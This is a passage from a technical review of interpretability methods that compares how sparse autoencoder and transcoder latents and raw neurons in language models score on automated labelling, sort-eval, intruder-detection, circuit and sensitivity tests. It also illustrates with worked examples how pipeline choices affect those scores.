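PRISM did worse on latents than on neurons. On Gemma 2, even its best label scored below all the single-label methods, and the mean score of 0.43 was worse than guessing. Kopf and colleagues take the results as further reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders improve interpretability. But several steps in PRISM are poorly suited to rarely active units, so the low scores may be due more to the method than to the latents.

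One problem is the choice of excerpts. Many latents are active no more than once per 50,000 tokens, and such a latent is active in at most about 1% of 512-token excerpts:

512 / 50,000 ≈ 0.01

A latent ten times rarer is active in 0.1% of excerpts. PRISM's sample from the top 1% would contain about 100 excerpts that activate it and 900 that do not. Most of the clusters would consist of unrelated text, and the explainer would still have to label them.

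Averaging also favours excerpts with many weak activations. An excerpt with 50 activations of 1 averages 0.10, while one with a single activation of 20 averages 0.04. The labels may then describe the weak activations and miss the strong one.

How averaging affects the test itself is less clear. If a latent is exactly zero on the control texts, a single active token gives a generated text a higher average than theirs, so averaging does no harm. But ordinary neurons usually have some activation on every token. A strong activation of 8 on one token adds only 8/512 ≈ 0.016 to the average, and differences in background activity between texts could easily hide that. So averaging may hurt scores more for neurons that respond to single words than for sparse latents.

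Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the highest activation in each text instead, because a unit may respond strongly to one token and not at all to the rest. They count a label as correct if sentences generated from it have a higher mean than neutral ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons, Transluce's labels passed this test 90% of the time, and the combined output-centric labels passed almost as often. In the PRISM benchmark, which averages over long texts, the mean difference was positive for only 63% and 58% of neurons. The two tests also differ in their control texts and text lengths, so averaging is only one possible reason for the gap.

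The results for GPT-2 Small suggest that many latents stayed at zero on the generated texts. The mean AUC of PRISM's labels was 0.51, but only 13% of labels had a positive mean difference. AUC counts ties as half, so a latent that is inactive on every text gets an AUC of 0.5 and a mean difference of zero. A latent that is active only on a few control texts gets an AUC slightly below 0.5 and a negative mean difference. Such results could mean that the labels are wrong, or that ten texts were too few to include the specific words that activate the latent.

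### NeuronScope's splitting and refinement

*NeuronScope* does not fix the number of labels in advance. It gives different tasks to several language-model "agents", which are mostly copies of GPT-4o with different prompts:

1. One agent reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes long explanations that include every plausible pattern.
2. A second splits these into single statements, each beginning with "This neuron activates when".
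3. An embedding model turns the statements into vectors, and the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups similar ones. HDBSCAN looks for dense groups and can leave outliers unassigned, so the number of groups can vary from neuron to neuron. The statement nearest the centre of each group becomes its label.
4. A refinement agent reads the earlier versions of a label along with their scores and proposes eight new ones. The candidate with the highest simulation score survives. This continues for up to five rounds.

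The researchers tested the method on four layers in each of three models, using the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often. The table gives the range over the four layers.

| Model | Labels per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.06–0.10 |
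| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.10 |

NeuronScope scored higher with refinement than without it in all 12 layers. Both versions have the same number of labels, so this comparison doesn't test whether several labels are better than one. The paper compares NeuronScope with Transluce's single labels only through examples, without scores.

Refinement also benefits from multiple attempts, since five rounds of eight candidates give 40 chances to score well. The highest of 40 independent, normally distributed values is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so random differences with a standard deviation of 0.025 to 0.045 would produce gains of 0.05 to 0.10. The effect of chance may be smaller here, because the candidates build on each other and the simulator scores them on the same texts. *NeuronScope* reports that scores rose quickly and levelled off after about five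 rounds, but the best of a growing number of random values follows the same pattern. The simulator scores candidates on text that the explainer did not see, but these scores also determine which candidate wins, so a fair estimate of the gain would need separate texts that were not used to choose the winner.

### What happens to concepts during splitting

Splitting can lose information. For one Llama neuron, the agents wrote three long explanations. The first was about calculation, with words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", and the other two were about comments and unfinished code. After splitting and clustering, six labels remained, and none mentioned calculation. One label linked the plus sign to Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, although none of the original explanations had mentioned it.

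The number of labels is not a reliable count of concepts either. Three of the six labels for this neuron concerned the "#" symbol or the start of a comment. Another neuron received one label for the word "Rolla", one for towns with notable institutions, and one for any town or city in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each label covers the one before it. Transluce's single label for the same neuron named eight American towns, often mentioned with a university, and may be more precise than all three.

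Refinement can also make a label too narrow. For a neuron that responds to sequences and combinations, one refined label described "combo" as the pairing of "rabadon and void staff", two items from a video game. That label would predict the neuron's activations well on a few texts about the game but fail on every other use of the word.

*NeuronScope* looks for the label that best predicts activations within each component, meaning the texts that activate the neuron because of one concept. On the citations-and-recipes neuron, "legal citations" would be scored only on citations and "recipes" only on recipes. This avoids penalising a label for activity that another label explains. But if the first agent misses the recipes, no component exists for them, and "legal citations" can get a perfect score. The score also doesn't count a label's false predictions on texts outside its component.

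The paper's general definition of the score uses a validation set without dividing it into components. Scoring each label on all of a neuron's activity would limit the scores of correct labels, because each label would account for only part of that activity. For a rarely active neuron with two equally common and equally strong concepts, each exact label could reach a correlation of only about 0.71. With five such concepts the limit would be 0.45, so the average would fall as the description became more complete. Under either definition, the result is an average over separate labels, not a score for the whole set.

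### Scoring a set of labels together

A joint score treats the labels as one prediction, which a passage fits if it fits at least one label. Neither PRISM nor NeuronScope reports such a score. The following calculation illustrates it with the invented neuron, which, out of 10,000 passages, is active on 60 with citations and 40 with recipes.

Coverage is the share of active passages that fit at least one label. Among passages that fit at least one label, precision is the share on which the neuron is active. Joint F1 is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision. The adjusted score subtracts an arbitrary 0.02 for each label to discourage long lists. The last two columns give the best and the mean F1 when each label is scored separately. In the third row, each of the five labels fits 20 passages.

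| Set of labels | Coverage | Precision | Joint F1 | Adjusted score | Best label | Mean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal citations | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Legal citations; recipes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Three types of citation; two types of recipe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Legal citations; recipes; text with numbers and abbreviations | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

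Adding "recipes" to "legal citations" raises the joint F1 from 0.75 to 1, but the best separate score stays at 0.75 and the mean of the separate scores falls. Adding the vague label about numbers sharply lowers the set's precision, because that label fits 900 inactive passages, but the best separate score still doesn't change.

Removing labels one at a time shows what each contributes to the score. Removing "recipes" lowers the score of the two-label set to 0.75, while removing the vague label from the last set raises its score from 0.18 to 1. This would help identify faulty labels in a long list.

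Coverage can also take the strength of activations into account. If the activation is 10 on citations and 4 on recipes, "legal citations" covers 60% of the active passages but 79% of the total activation:

(60 × 10) / (60 × 10 + 40 × 4) ≈ 0.79

A study would have to say which version it uses, and it would still need held-out natural text that contains the rarer concepts.

The penalty per label matters for measuring how polysemantic a unit is. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out that a unit with five unrelated concepts can score as well as a monosemantic one if its explanation lists all five. In the joint score, only the number of labels separates the two cases, since coverage and precision can be the same for both. The penalty also favours two labels, one for citations and one for recipes, over five that describe the same concepts in more detail.

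An explainer could avoid the penalty for extra labels by writing "legal citations or recipes" as one label. A penalty per word would discourage this, and some methods already limit length. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes separate parts of a neuron's weights, then merges these descriptions into one of no more than 50 words. However, when Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model summarise a unit's separate descriptions, the summaries did worse in their tests than descriptions placed one after another.

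## Neurons and dictionary latents compared on the same tests

Researchers can replace neurons with dictionary latents instead of giving each neuron more labels, hoping that one label per unit will then be enough. Latents scored lower than neurons in PRISM, but tests better suited to rarely active units give more mixed results, partly because many latents are close copies of neurons.

### How latents replace neurons

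An SAE has an encoder, which computes the latents' activations z from an activation vector h, and a decoder, which rebuilds h from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Each latent has a row of W_enc, which holds the weights that determine when it is active, and a column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

A layer with two neurons shows how this can separate concepts. Suppose legal citations produce the activation vector (10, 3), recipes produce (4, 8), and all other text produces (0, 0). Both neurons respond to both concepts. Two latents could compute

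z₁ = ReLU(n₁ − n₂) and z₂ = ReLU(n₂ − n₁)

The first latent, z₁, is 7 on citations and 0 on recipes, while the second, z₂, is 0 on citations and 4 on recipes. The SAE reconstructs both vectors exactly with the decoder directions (10/7, 3/7) and (1, 2). "Legal citations" is now a complete label for the first latent, and "recipes" is a complete label for the second.

Nobody knows a real layer's features in advance, so training has to find their directions from the activation vectors alone. One label per latent is enough only if training finds those directions and each latent is active whenever its feature is present.

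The equations for a transcoder are similar, with x as the MLP's input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

The MLP's neurons work much like the transcoder's latents. Each responds to certain directions in the input and adds its own direction to the output. A transcoder is therefore like a second MLP with many more units but few active at once. One transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, replaces a layer's 10,240 neurons with 262,144 latents, about 47 of which are active on an average token.

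Researchers at Anthropic also considered training language models without superposition, so that no dictionary would be necessary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, explain why they gave this up. Take a model with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron is active only on A, the model predicts A's word correctly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is

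¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is active on both A and B, the model always chooses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. SAEs minimise squared error instead, which does not necessarily have this effect.

### Anthropic's comparison from 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

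Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated neurons and latents without knowing which were which. The team drew examples from 11 equal intervals of each neuron or latent's activation range, so that he would not judge them only by their strongest examples. The rating combined Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the examples and the words the neuron or latent promotes. The team regarded those rated above 8 as quite interpretable. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

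Latents also scored higher in automated tests. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict activations on 60 short excerpts, half of them random and half from across the unit's activation range. Its predictions were clearly better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the unit promotes a given word. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

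The human ratings came from one person and covered only 162 units, but the gap is large. It is less certain how far it applies to bigger models. In this model, latents had little in common with individual neurons. The neuron most similar to a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, had a correlation of only 0.18 with that latent. Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model and found that a single neuron explained the decoder direction well for just 4% of latents, while 92% of the directions were spread over many neurons.

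### Sort evals

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the comparison on current open models after changing how they treat neurons. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, so it can be strongly negative or strongly positive. The two signs often correspond to different inputs, so the researchers count each neuron as two units. They also keep only the strongest activations in a layer at each token, usually between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. Latents already have these advantages, since they are never negative and mostly zero.

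A sort eval measures how interpretable the units are. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, sees ten excerpts that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B. It then sees one more excerpt and must choose which of the two units it activates. Random guessing would be right half the time. The test needs no labels, so a poor explainer cannot lower the score.

When the researchers used each unit's strongest examples as the ten excerpts, neurons in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as latents. When they instead divided each unit's examples into ten groups by strength and drew one from each, neurons did noticeably worse.

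A high sort eval score does not prove that a unit is monosemantic. For example, the invented neuron is active on 60 citations and 40 recipes, more strongly on the citations. An even sample of ten would contain six citations and four recipes. A judge who sees another recipe can match it to those four, so a neuron with two clear concepts can get a perfect score. The fall in the neurons' scores therefore suggests that their weaker activations are more varied than two clear concepts, or follow no pattern that the judge can recognise.

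A further test suggests that the activations do contain recognisable groups. For each of 50 neurons, the researchers divided up to 4,096 strong activations into 16 clusters according to which other neurons were active. A Claude model then saw ten examples from each of two clusters of the same neuron and assigned a new example to the correct cluster 93% of the time. The researchers add that some activations fit no clear theme.

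### Latents that copy a neuron

A latent and a neuron can be compared directly through their weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. The table uses a threshold of 0.6 and covers one layer per model, two-thirds of the way through.

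| Model | Share of latents that copy a neuron | Share of all latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

The second share is much larger because the copies are active far more often. In Gemma 3 4B, about 23,000 copies produce 63.8% of the activations, and about 152,000 other latents that are ever active produce the rest. An average copy is therefore active about 12 times as often as another latent:

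(0.638 / 23,000) / (0.362 / 152,000) ≈ 12

Among the dictionaries tested at this depth, copies account for the smallest share of activations in Llama 3.2 1B, at 38%. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, they account for between 14% and 59% of activations, averaged over the second half of each model. Copies are usually less common in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, they account for 22% of activations in the first half and 53% in the second.

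A copy is active on only some of the inputs that activate its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy was active about a third as often as the neuron, even when the researchers counted only activations that ranked among the layer's 32 strongest. A label that fits the copy may therefore miss some of what the neuron does. The difference may also explain part of the latents' advantage in the sort eval, because a copy that leaves out its neuron's weaker activations avoids the examples that are hardest to interpret.

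The remaining latents make up most of each dictionary, but many of them may be artifacts of a particular training run. In most of the Top-K transcoders that the researchers trained twice, the majority of latents that appeared in both runs were copies of neurons.

### Rebuilding the activations and matching the output

Sort evals measure only what activates a unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLPs with either transcoders or the strongest neurons to test whether the units preserve what the model computes. They measured error in the MLP outputs as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. They also measured the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities of the original and altered models.

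Keeping only the strongest neurons initially gave poor results, with an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output. With this correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders in every model tested, although their FVU remained higher. Adding a learned shortcut from the layer's input reduced the FVU further but did not improve the KL divergence.

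A replacement can have a low value on one error and a high value on the other because the rest of the model does not use every part of an MLP's output equally. Suppose the output has one component with a variance of 9 that later layers do not use, and another with a variance of 1 that they use. A replacement that reproduces only the first component has an FVU of 0.1 but loses everything the model uses, while one that reproduces only the second has an FVU of 0.9 but leaves the predictions unchanged.

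This comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained only for reconstruction. A fairer comparison would give transcoders a similar correction.

A third measurement, which does not depend on that correction, uses cosine similarity to compare how the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the copies alone, and about 0.05 for the other latents alone. The copies therefore account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP on this test, although that agreement is not high.

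### Rare word pairs and the colour red

Dictionaries should have the greatest advantage on concepts too specific to have their own neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they collected texts with both words together and texts with only one, then looked for units in the first six layers that distinguished the two sets.

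In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron for each pair had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, while the best single latent had 0.96 to 0.99. The paper also reports an average of 0.988 for neurons, which corresponds to its detailed results for groups of eight, so a small group of neurons can identify a word pair almost perfectly.

The difference was much larger when the researchers looked at which ordinary text activated each chosen unit most strongly. The strongest example contained the target word pair in 75.6% of cases for latents, but almost never for neurons.

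The AUC can be high in such cases because it depends only on how the neuron's activations rank the texts in the test. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on "social security", 1 on texts with only one of the words, and 20 on lists of bank holidays. Its AUC for distinguishing "social security" from the single-word texts is 1, but its strongest examples would all be lists of bank holidays, so its label would describe those instead. The word pair is a distributed feature that several neurons represent as one of their weaker concepts.

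The advantage of latents also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. In one transcoder for Qwen 3 4B, 21.7% of the chosen latents had the word pair in their strongest example, compared with only 2.6% in another transcoder with a similar AUC. Models with more neurons may need dictionaries less. Gemma 4 26B-A4B divides most of its neurons among 128 groups, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. Its expert neurons matched 20.1% of the word pairs.

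On broader concepts, neurons did at least as well as latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 classification tasks on subjects such as sentiment, programming languages and toxic text. With one unit per task, neurons in Gemma 3 4B had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.849 for latents. Given the word-pair result, a high AUC is weak evidence that any single neuron represents the concept.

A closer look at one prompt shows what a dictionary can add. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent" and "visible", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-looking words such as "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder has a latent whose strongest examples all contain "red". Its decoder direction is approximately

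0.68 × (red and transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + smaller amounts of two other neurons

This combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent's direction, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The concept is spread over several polysemantic neurons, and the latent represents it in one unit that a short label can describe.

### Circuits built from neurons

A circuit is a set of units that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers have often built circuits from latents because they expected neuron circuits to be too large to understand. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should, for example, prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

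They scored each unit's influence on this preference, kept the most influential ones, and set all the others to their average activations. The faithfulness of the circuit is

(m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

where m is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb, and "none" means that every unit is at its average. If the full model has a difference of 4, the circuit 3.8 and the model with no active circuit 0, the faithfulness is 0.95.

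About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE latents. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons had found them much larger. Previous work often used an MLP's outputs instead of its neuron activations, which made circuits about 100 times larger. It also relied on a less accurate method of estimating influence.

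The neurons in a small circuit are not necessarily monosemantic. All the prompts follow a few sentence templates, and the same neurons may do something unrelated in other text.

Studies of neurons and latents can also identify the same circuit. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that are important for addition. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a transcoder for that layer that contribute to the same part of the output, most of them aligned with those neurons. Removing the latents' contributions reduced accuracy to 31%.

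### Do a unit's examples belong together?

Like sort evals, other label-free tests work directly with a unit's examples. Paulo and Belrose (2025) use intruder detection in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. The judge sees four excerpts that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to identify the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. All four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range.

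Paulo and Belrose tested 56 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. The researchers themselves served as the human judges and found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for one in three latents and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in much the same order as the human judges, with a correlation of 0.85, but usually gave them lower scores.

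Intruder detection can overlook a second concept. If citations always activate the invented neuron more strongly than recipes, each tenth of its range contains only one of the two, and a careful judge would always find the intruder. If both activate it equally, the four excerpts will often be a mixture. There is a 16% chance that all four share a concept and a 35% chance of two from each. In both cases, only the intruder stands alone. In the remaining 50%, one citation or recipe also stands alone, and the judge has to guess between two excerpts. The expected accuracy is

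0.16 + 0.35 + 0.50 / 2 ≈ 0.75

This is higher than the human average of 65% for real latents. An accuracy of 75% could therefore come from a unit with either two clear concepts or one slightly unclear concept.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version of the test that can show whether a latent responds to different things at different activation strengths. All five excerpts activate the latent, but one comes from a different tenth of its activation range. If the latent represents a single yes-or-no property, accuracy should be close to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With four excerpts from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. Many latents therefore respond to something different at low strength, which could be a weaker form of the same concept or another concept entirely. With four weak excerpts and one strong one, accuracy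 was only about 13%, and Paulo and Belrose could not fully explain the asymmetry.

Other label-free scores measure how similar a unit's examples are. The Monosemanticity Score, for latents in image models, is the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the images that activate a latent, with more weight given to strong activations. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, point out that the result depends heavily on the embedding model. The average similarity between any two images was 0.52 with CLIP but 0.07 with DINOv3, so CLIP makes every latent look more coherent.

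Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs no embedding model. It describes each image by the set of latents that are active on it. For two images, the similarity is

latents active on both images / latents active on at least one

The Tversky score for a latent is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it. On SAEs trained on DINOv3, its correlation with the Monosemanticity Score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. The two scores sometimes disagreed in useful ways. One latent responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The Tversky score was 0.12 for the first and 0.05 for the second, while the Monosemanticity Score was about 0.3 for both but slightly higher for the second.

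The Tversky score depends on the other latents in the dictionary. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces a general latent for feathers with separate ones for different feather colours. Two pictures of birds may then have fewer active latents in common, which would lower the score of an unchanged "bird" latent.

Averages over pairs also say little about small concepts. If a second concept accounts for a share m of a unit's examples, the proportion of pairs that mix the two concepts is

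2m(1 − m)

This is 48% when m is 0.4 but only 9.5% when m is 0.05. A latent with a small unrelated concept would score almost as well as one without it.

### Splitting and absorption

One reason a concept may not have its own latent is splitting, where a larger dictionary divides the concept among several latents. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384.

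The three latents responded to real differences in the text. One was active mainly on letters and another on digits. The third seemed to have no clear pattern until the researchers decoded its examples and found ordinary readable text. The label "base64 text" is true of all three but too broad for each, while a more exact label for any one covers only part of the concept.

Absorption creates gaps that are harder to see. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes it, citing Chanin and colleagues, as a general latent such as "maths" staying inactive where a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. The training penalty encourages this. Suppose maths and algebra have directions p and c, both of length 1 and at right angles, and a passage about algebra has the activation vector p + c. With a separate latent for each direction, both have an activation of 1, and the total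 is 2. If the algebra latent's own direction points along p + c, it can rebuild the vector alone with an activation of

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

Training favours the second solution because it reconstructs equally well with a smaller penalty. The maths latent then activates on maths passages except those about algebra.

Competition between latents can have a similar effect in Top-K dictionaries. Zhang and colleagues note that whether a latent is active in these dictionaries depends partly on the scores of the other latents.

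An invented dictionary shows how these gaps can go unnoticed. Of 10,000 passages, 100 are about maths: 30 on algebra, 20 on geometry and 50 on other branches. Three latents respond to these passages and to no others.

| Label | Passages that fit | Passages that activate the latent | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 100 | 50 (other topics only) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
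| Algebra | 30 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Geometry | 20 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

All three labels have perfect recall and, after rounding, perfect balanced accuracy. But someone who used the "maths" latent to find passages about maths would miss half of them, and would still miss 11 of the 100 using all three latents.

Precision reveals the problem only if the test includes maths passages that do not activate the maths latent. A sample of 100 random inactive passages has about a 60% chance of including no such passages. Changing the label to "maths other than algebra and geometry" would give the first latent a perfect score on every metric, but the dictionary would still miss the same 11 passages.

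### Latents that miss similar texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for such gaps without writing a label. They give 15 short texts that activate a latent to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. This is close to a label's precision, but the latent's own examples take the place of the label.

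The researchers sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most were unsuitable for the test because they were too rarely active or often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the examples. Of the 2,061 that remained, most had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

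With only ten texts per latent, chance could account for some of the 82. If the texts are independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has about a 3% probability of scoring 0.5 or less. The probability that it scores 0.2 or less is below one in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

Poorly written texts probably don't explain the failures either. Human judges compared 62 of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with the latent's real examples. They could not tell 79% of them apart from the real examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the latent. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

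A latent can still have low sensitivity because it responds to a distinction that people do not notice. For example, strings that activate the base64 latent for readable text would look like any other base64 to most readers, and a language model asked for similar strings might produce ones that decode to nonsense. The latent would correctly stay inactive on those strings and get a low score. Low sensitivity therefore shows that the obvious description is too broad, but not whether absorption is the cause.

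Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE. For the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, the researchers had to exclude 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. The remaining latents are probably simpler than average, particularly in the largest dictionaries, so the real decline may be steeper than measured.

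## How pipelines, test items and random baselines affect scores

Researchers usually compare dictionaries, neurons and labelling methods using scores from a language model. A score depends on the unit and its label, but also on which texts researchers search, which examples the explainer is given, and how a program builds the test items. A high score may also be weak evidence of what the network has learned. Several recent studies measured these effects, mostly for dictionary latents.

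### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, but *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced two tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a scorer model reads the explanation and several passages, then predicts which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation. Correct items have marks on active tokens, and incorrect items have them on other tokens. An explanation that describes only a passage's topic can score well in detection, while fuzzing also tests whether the explanation identifies the right tokens.

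Both tests usually report balanced accuracy or AUC. For the invented neuron, the explanation "legal citations" again has a balanced accuracy of 0.8 if the active passages include citations and recipes in their usual proportion, and 1 if the test uses only the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.

Purity, the score from *FADE*, depends on how natural texts rank by activation. The scorer rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the label's concept, and the researchers discard the 1s and rank the rest. At each text that fits the label, they calculate the share of texts so far that fit, and then average these shares. If the order is citation, recipe, citation, recipe, the purity of "legal citations" is

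(1/1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83

It would be 1 if both citations came first.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested whether a latent keeps its score when researchers change a choice that has nothing to do with the latent. The study used roughly 250 latents per experiment from each of two models, Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The researchers varied four things separately:

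- the corpus, which was the Pile (a mixed text collection), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code
- the sample of examples, with five random draws of ten from each latent's 100 strongest passages
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation.

They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

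The variance between latents reflects stable differences in their scores. The variance within latents is how much one latent's score moves when the condition changes. If the first is 0.03 and the second is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Researchers conventionally call that good and anything below 0.5 poor. An estimate can be slightly negative when two scores of the same latent are no more alike than scores of different latents.

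Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

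Rewording an explanation had little effect on scores except in fuzzing, but drawing a new sample of examples made simulation and purity scores useless for telling latents apart. Detection was the most stable metric, though its intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was still poor when the sample or corpus changed.

The ICC falls when latents all score about the same, even if each latent's score changes little between repeats. In the sampling experiment, detection averaged about 0.61 and fuzzing about 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5, and the standard deviation between latents was only about 0.05. Some of the low ICC values may therefore come from tests that barely separated the latents.

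The researchers also estimated each choice's share of the total variance. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the sample of examples accounts for 59% and dictionary architecture for less than 7% according to the main text, but 50% and 2% according to the appendix. On every metric and for both models, architecture accounted for less variance than the four pipeline choices combined.

These percentages apply to single latents, and averaging over hundreds of latents cancels much of the noise. On Pythia-160M, an ordinary SAE had a mean simulation score of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. With about 250 latents each, the standard error of that difference is around 0.03, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On Apertus-8B, however, the Matryoshka SAE scored slightly higher.

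Choosing individual latents by score is much riskier. When 240 latents were scored on two different samples, the ten with the highest simulation scores on each overlapped no more than two random sets of ten would, which is 0.4 latents on average. For detection, the overlap was about twice chance on Pythia-160M and equal to chance on Apertus-8B. A researcher who picks the best-scoring latents for closer study would get an almost entirely different set after drawing new examples.

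### Can a second concept explain the changes?

A polysemantic unit can show a different concept in each sample. Suppose 10 of a latent's 100 strongest passages are about recipes and the rest are about citations. A random draw of ten contains no recipes with probability

(90 × 89 × … × 81) / (100 × 99 × … × 91) ≈ 0.33

Across five samples, there is an 86% chance that recipes appear in some but not others. The explainer would then write "legal citations" for one sample and perhaps "citations and recipes" for another, and the scores could change with the labels.

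Changing the corpus can have the same effect. One Apertus-8B latent was explained as titles and headings on the Pile, passive sentences on Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub, and its simulation score ranged from 0.48 to 0.81. This looks like the interpretability illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. But the score does not always change much when the explanation does. A Pythia-160M latent explained as bacterial species on the Pile and computer viruses on GitHub scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on all four corpora.

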